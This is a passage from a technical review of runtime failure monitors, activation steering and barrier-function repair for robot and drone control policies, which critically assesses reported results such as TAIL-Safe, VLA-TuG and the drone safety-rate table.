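until *Q* is no longer negative or ten attempts have passed. The trigger is partly white-box. The familiarity score is a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's own encoding of the image, and *Q* also receives that encoding, while the other two scores come from the cameras and the arm's position.

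Ahmed and Begum tested a policy on two tabletop tasks, moving the objects by up to 5 centimetres and turning them by up to 30 degrees. The policy alone succeeded in 20–25% of runs. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in every run, 200 per task in simulation and 50 per task on a real arm. Fifty successes in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Some of the success rates without TAIL-Safe can't be exact (25.0% of 50 runs is 12.5), but the gain is too large for that to matter.

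The test disturbances had the same range as those used to train *Q*. Ahmed and Begum report that *Q* becomes unreliable outside that range, so the 100% result applies only to disturbances like those in training. They also needed about 500 simulated runs per task, in a visual copy of the robot's surroundings.

A monitor that detects unsafe states well can still be a poor guide for correcting actions. TAIL-Safe tested one alternative that recognised unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.987, but in 97.4% of those states its score hardly changed with the action, and following the score's slope corrected only 6.9% of unsafe actions. TAIL-Safe's own method trains *Q* to peak at the demonstrated action and fall away smoothly on either side, and it corrected all of them. The test judged corrections by a reference version of *Q*, which favours a method trained to raise *Q*, but a flat score would be a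 poor guide however corrections were judged.

### Steering after a white-box alarm

Engineers can also steer a VLA by changing its hidden activations during a run, for example by adding a pattern associated with slower movement. Podolinsky and colleagues found that existing steering methods rarely use a calibrated alarm to decide when to act. Some steer all the time, some at fixed intervals, and some at points a person has specified in advance.

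VLA-TuG was meant to supply that alarm, and its trigger is fully white-box. Its abstract says it supports "lightweight steering that improves task success", while its introduction says only that steering can lead to higher success rates. Neither gives success rates with and without steering. The demonstrated corrections to the arm and wrist camera also provide little evidence about steering through activations. VLA-TuG's early-detection results are much better supported than its claim to improve performance.

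An early warning may not be enough to recover performance. Shen and colleagues report that Soddy and colleagues (2026) predicted failures of the model MemoryVLA early, but that none of the four interventions they then tried reliably improved success.

Some methods are designed to limit the damage instead. Podolinsky and colleagues list LFP, by Jeong and colleagues (2026), which comes with a statistical bound on harmful steering. Shen and colleagues describe *Mostly Harmless*, also by Jeong and colleagues (2026), which rewrites the robot's instruction but keeps the original when a calibrated predictor gives little evidence that a rewrite would help.

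A bound on harm limits the losses without promising a gain. Suppose steering spoils at most a share *α* of the runs that would have succeeded. By the formula of Shen and colleagues, overall success is then sure not to fall if steering rescues a share of failures of at least

*s* ≥ *αb*/(1 − *b*).

With *α* at 5%, steering must rescue 20% of failures if the policy succeeds 80% of the time, and 95% of failures if the policy succeeds 95% of the time, so a bound that is adequate for a mediocre policy can be far too loose for a good one.

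### Repair by retraining

An alarm can also improve later runs by showing where the controller needs more training. Neural Simplex does this while the fallback drives. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, do it offline and without a fallback. They train a controller together with a *barrier function* *B*, a second network that is meant to prove the controller safe. The proof holds if *B* is at least zero in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and satisfies

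d*B*/d*t* + *B* ≥ 0

wherever *B* is at least zero. The last condition slows any fall in *B* as it nears zero, so the system can't cross into the unsafe states.

A trained network usually breaks these conditions somewhere. The monitor checks simulated runs and flags states where a condition fails, which can happen before any collision. It adds these states to the training data for both networks. A second version estimates how soon a violation could occur and flags states in advance. Yu and colleagues call their setting "black-box" because they don't know the system's equations. Their monitors are also black-box in that they read no hidden activations, although they need the barrier function.

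They tested this on a simulated drone that had to avoid 1,024 others. The safety rate is the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe states, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training data added | States flagged | Safety rate | Time the condition on d*B*/d*t* held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | not reported |
| Violations of the barrier conditions as well | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
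| Predicted violations, one choice of thresholds | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |

Flagging violations of the conditions cut the time spent in unsafe states from 6.0% to 0.9%. The simple monitor flagged more states but cut it only to 3.4%. The controller seems to learn more from the states leading up to a collision than from the collision itself.

The repaired controller is still not proven safe, because the last condition fails about 9% of the time. Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that repair will improve a controller, though it never made one worse in their tests, and they recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. The safety rate also doesn't show how many runs had a collision, because a drone that spends 0.9% of its time in unsafe states could enter them briefly on most flights or for longer on a few.
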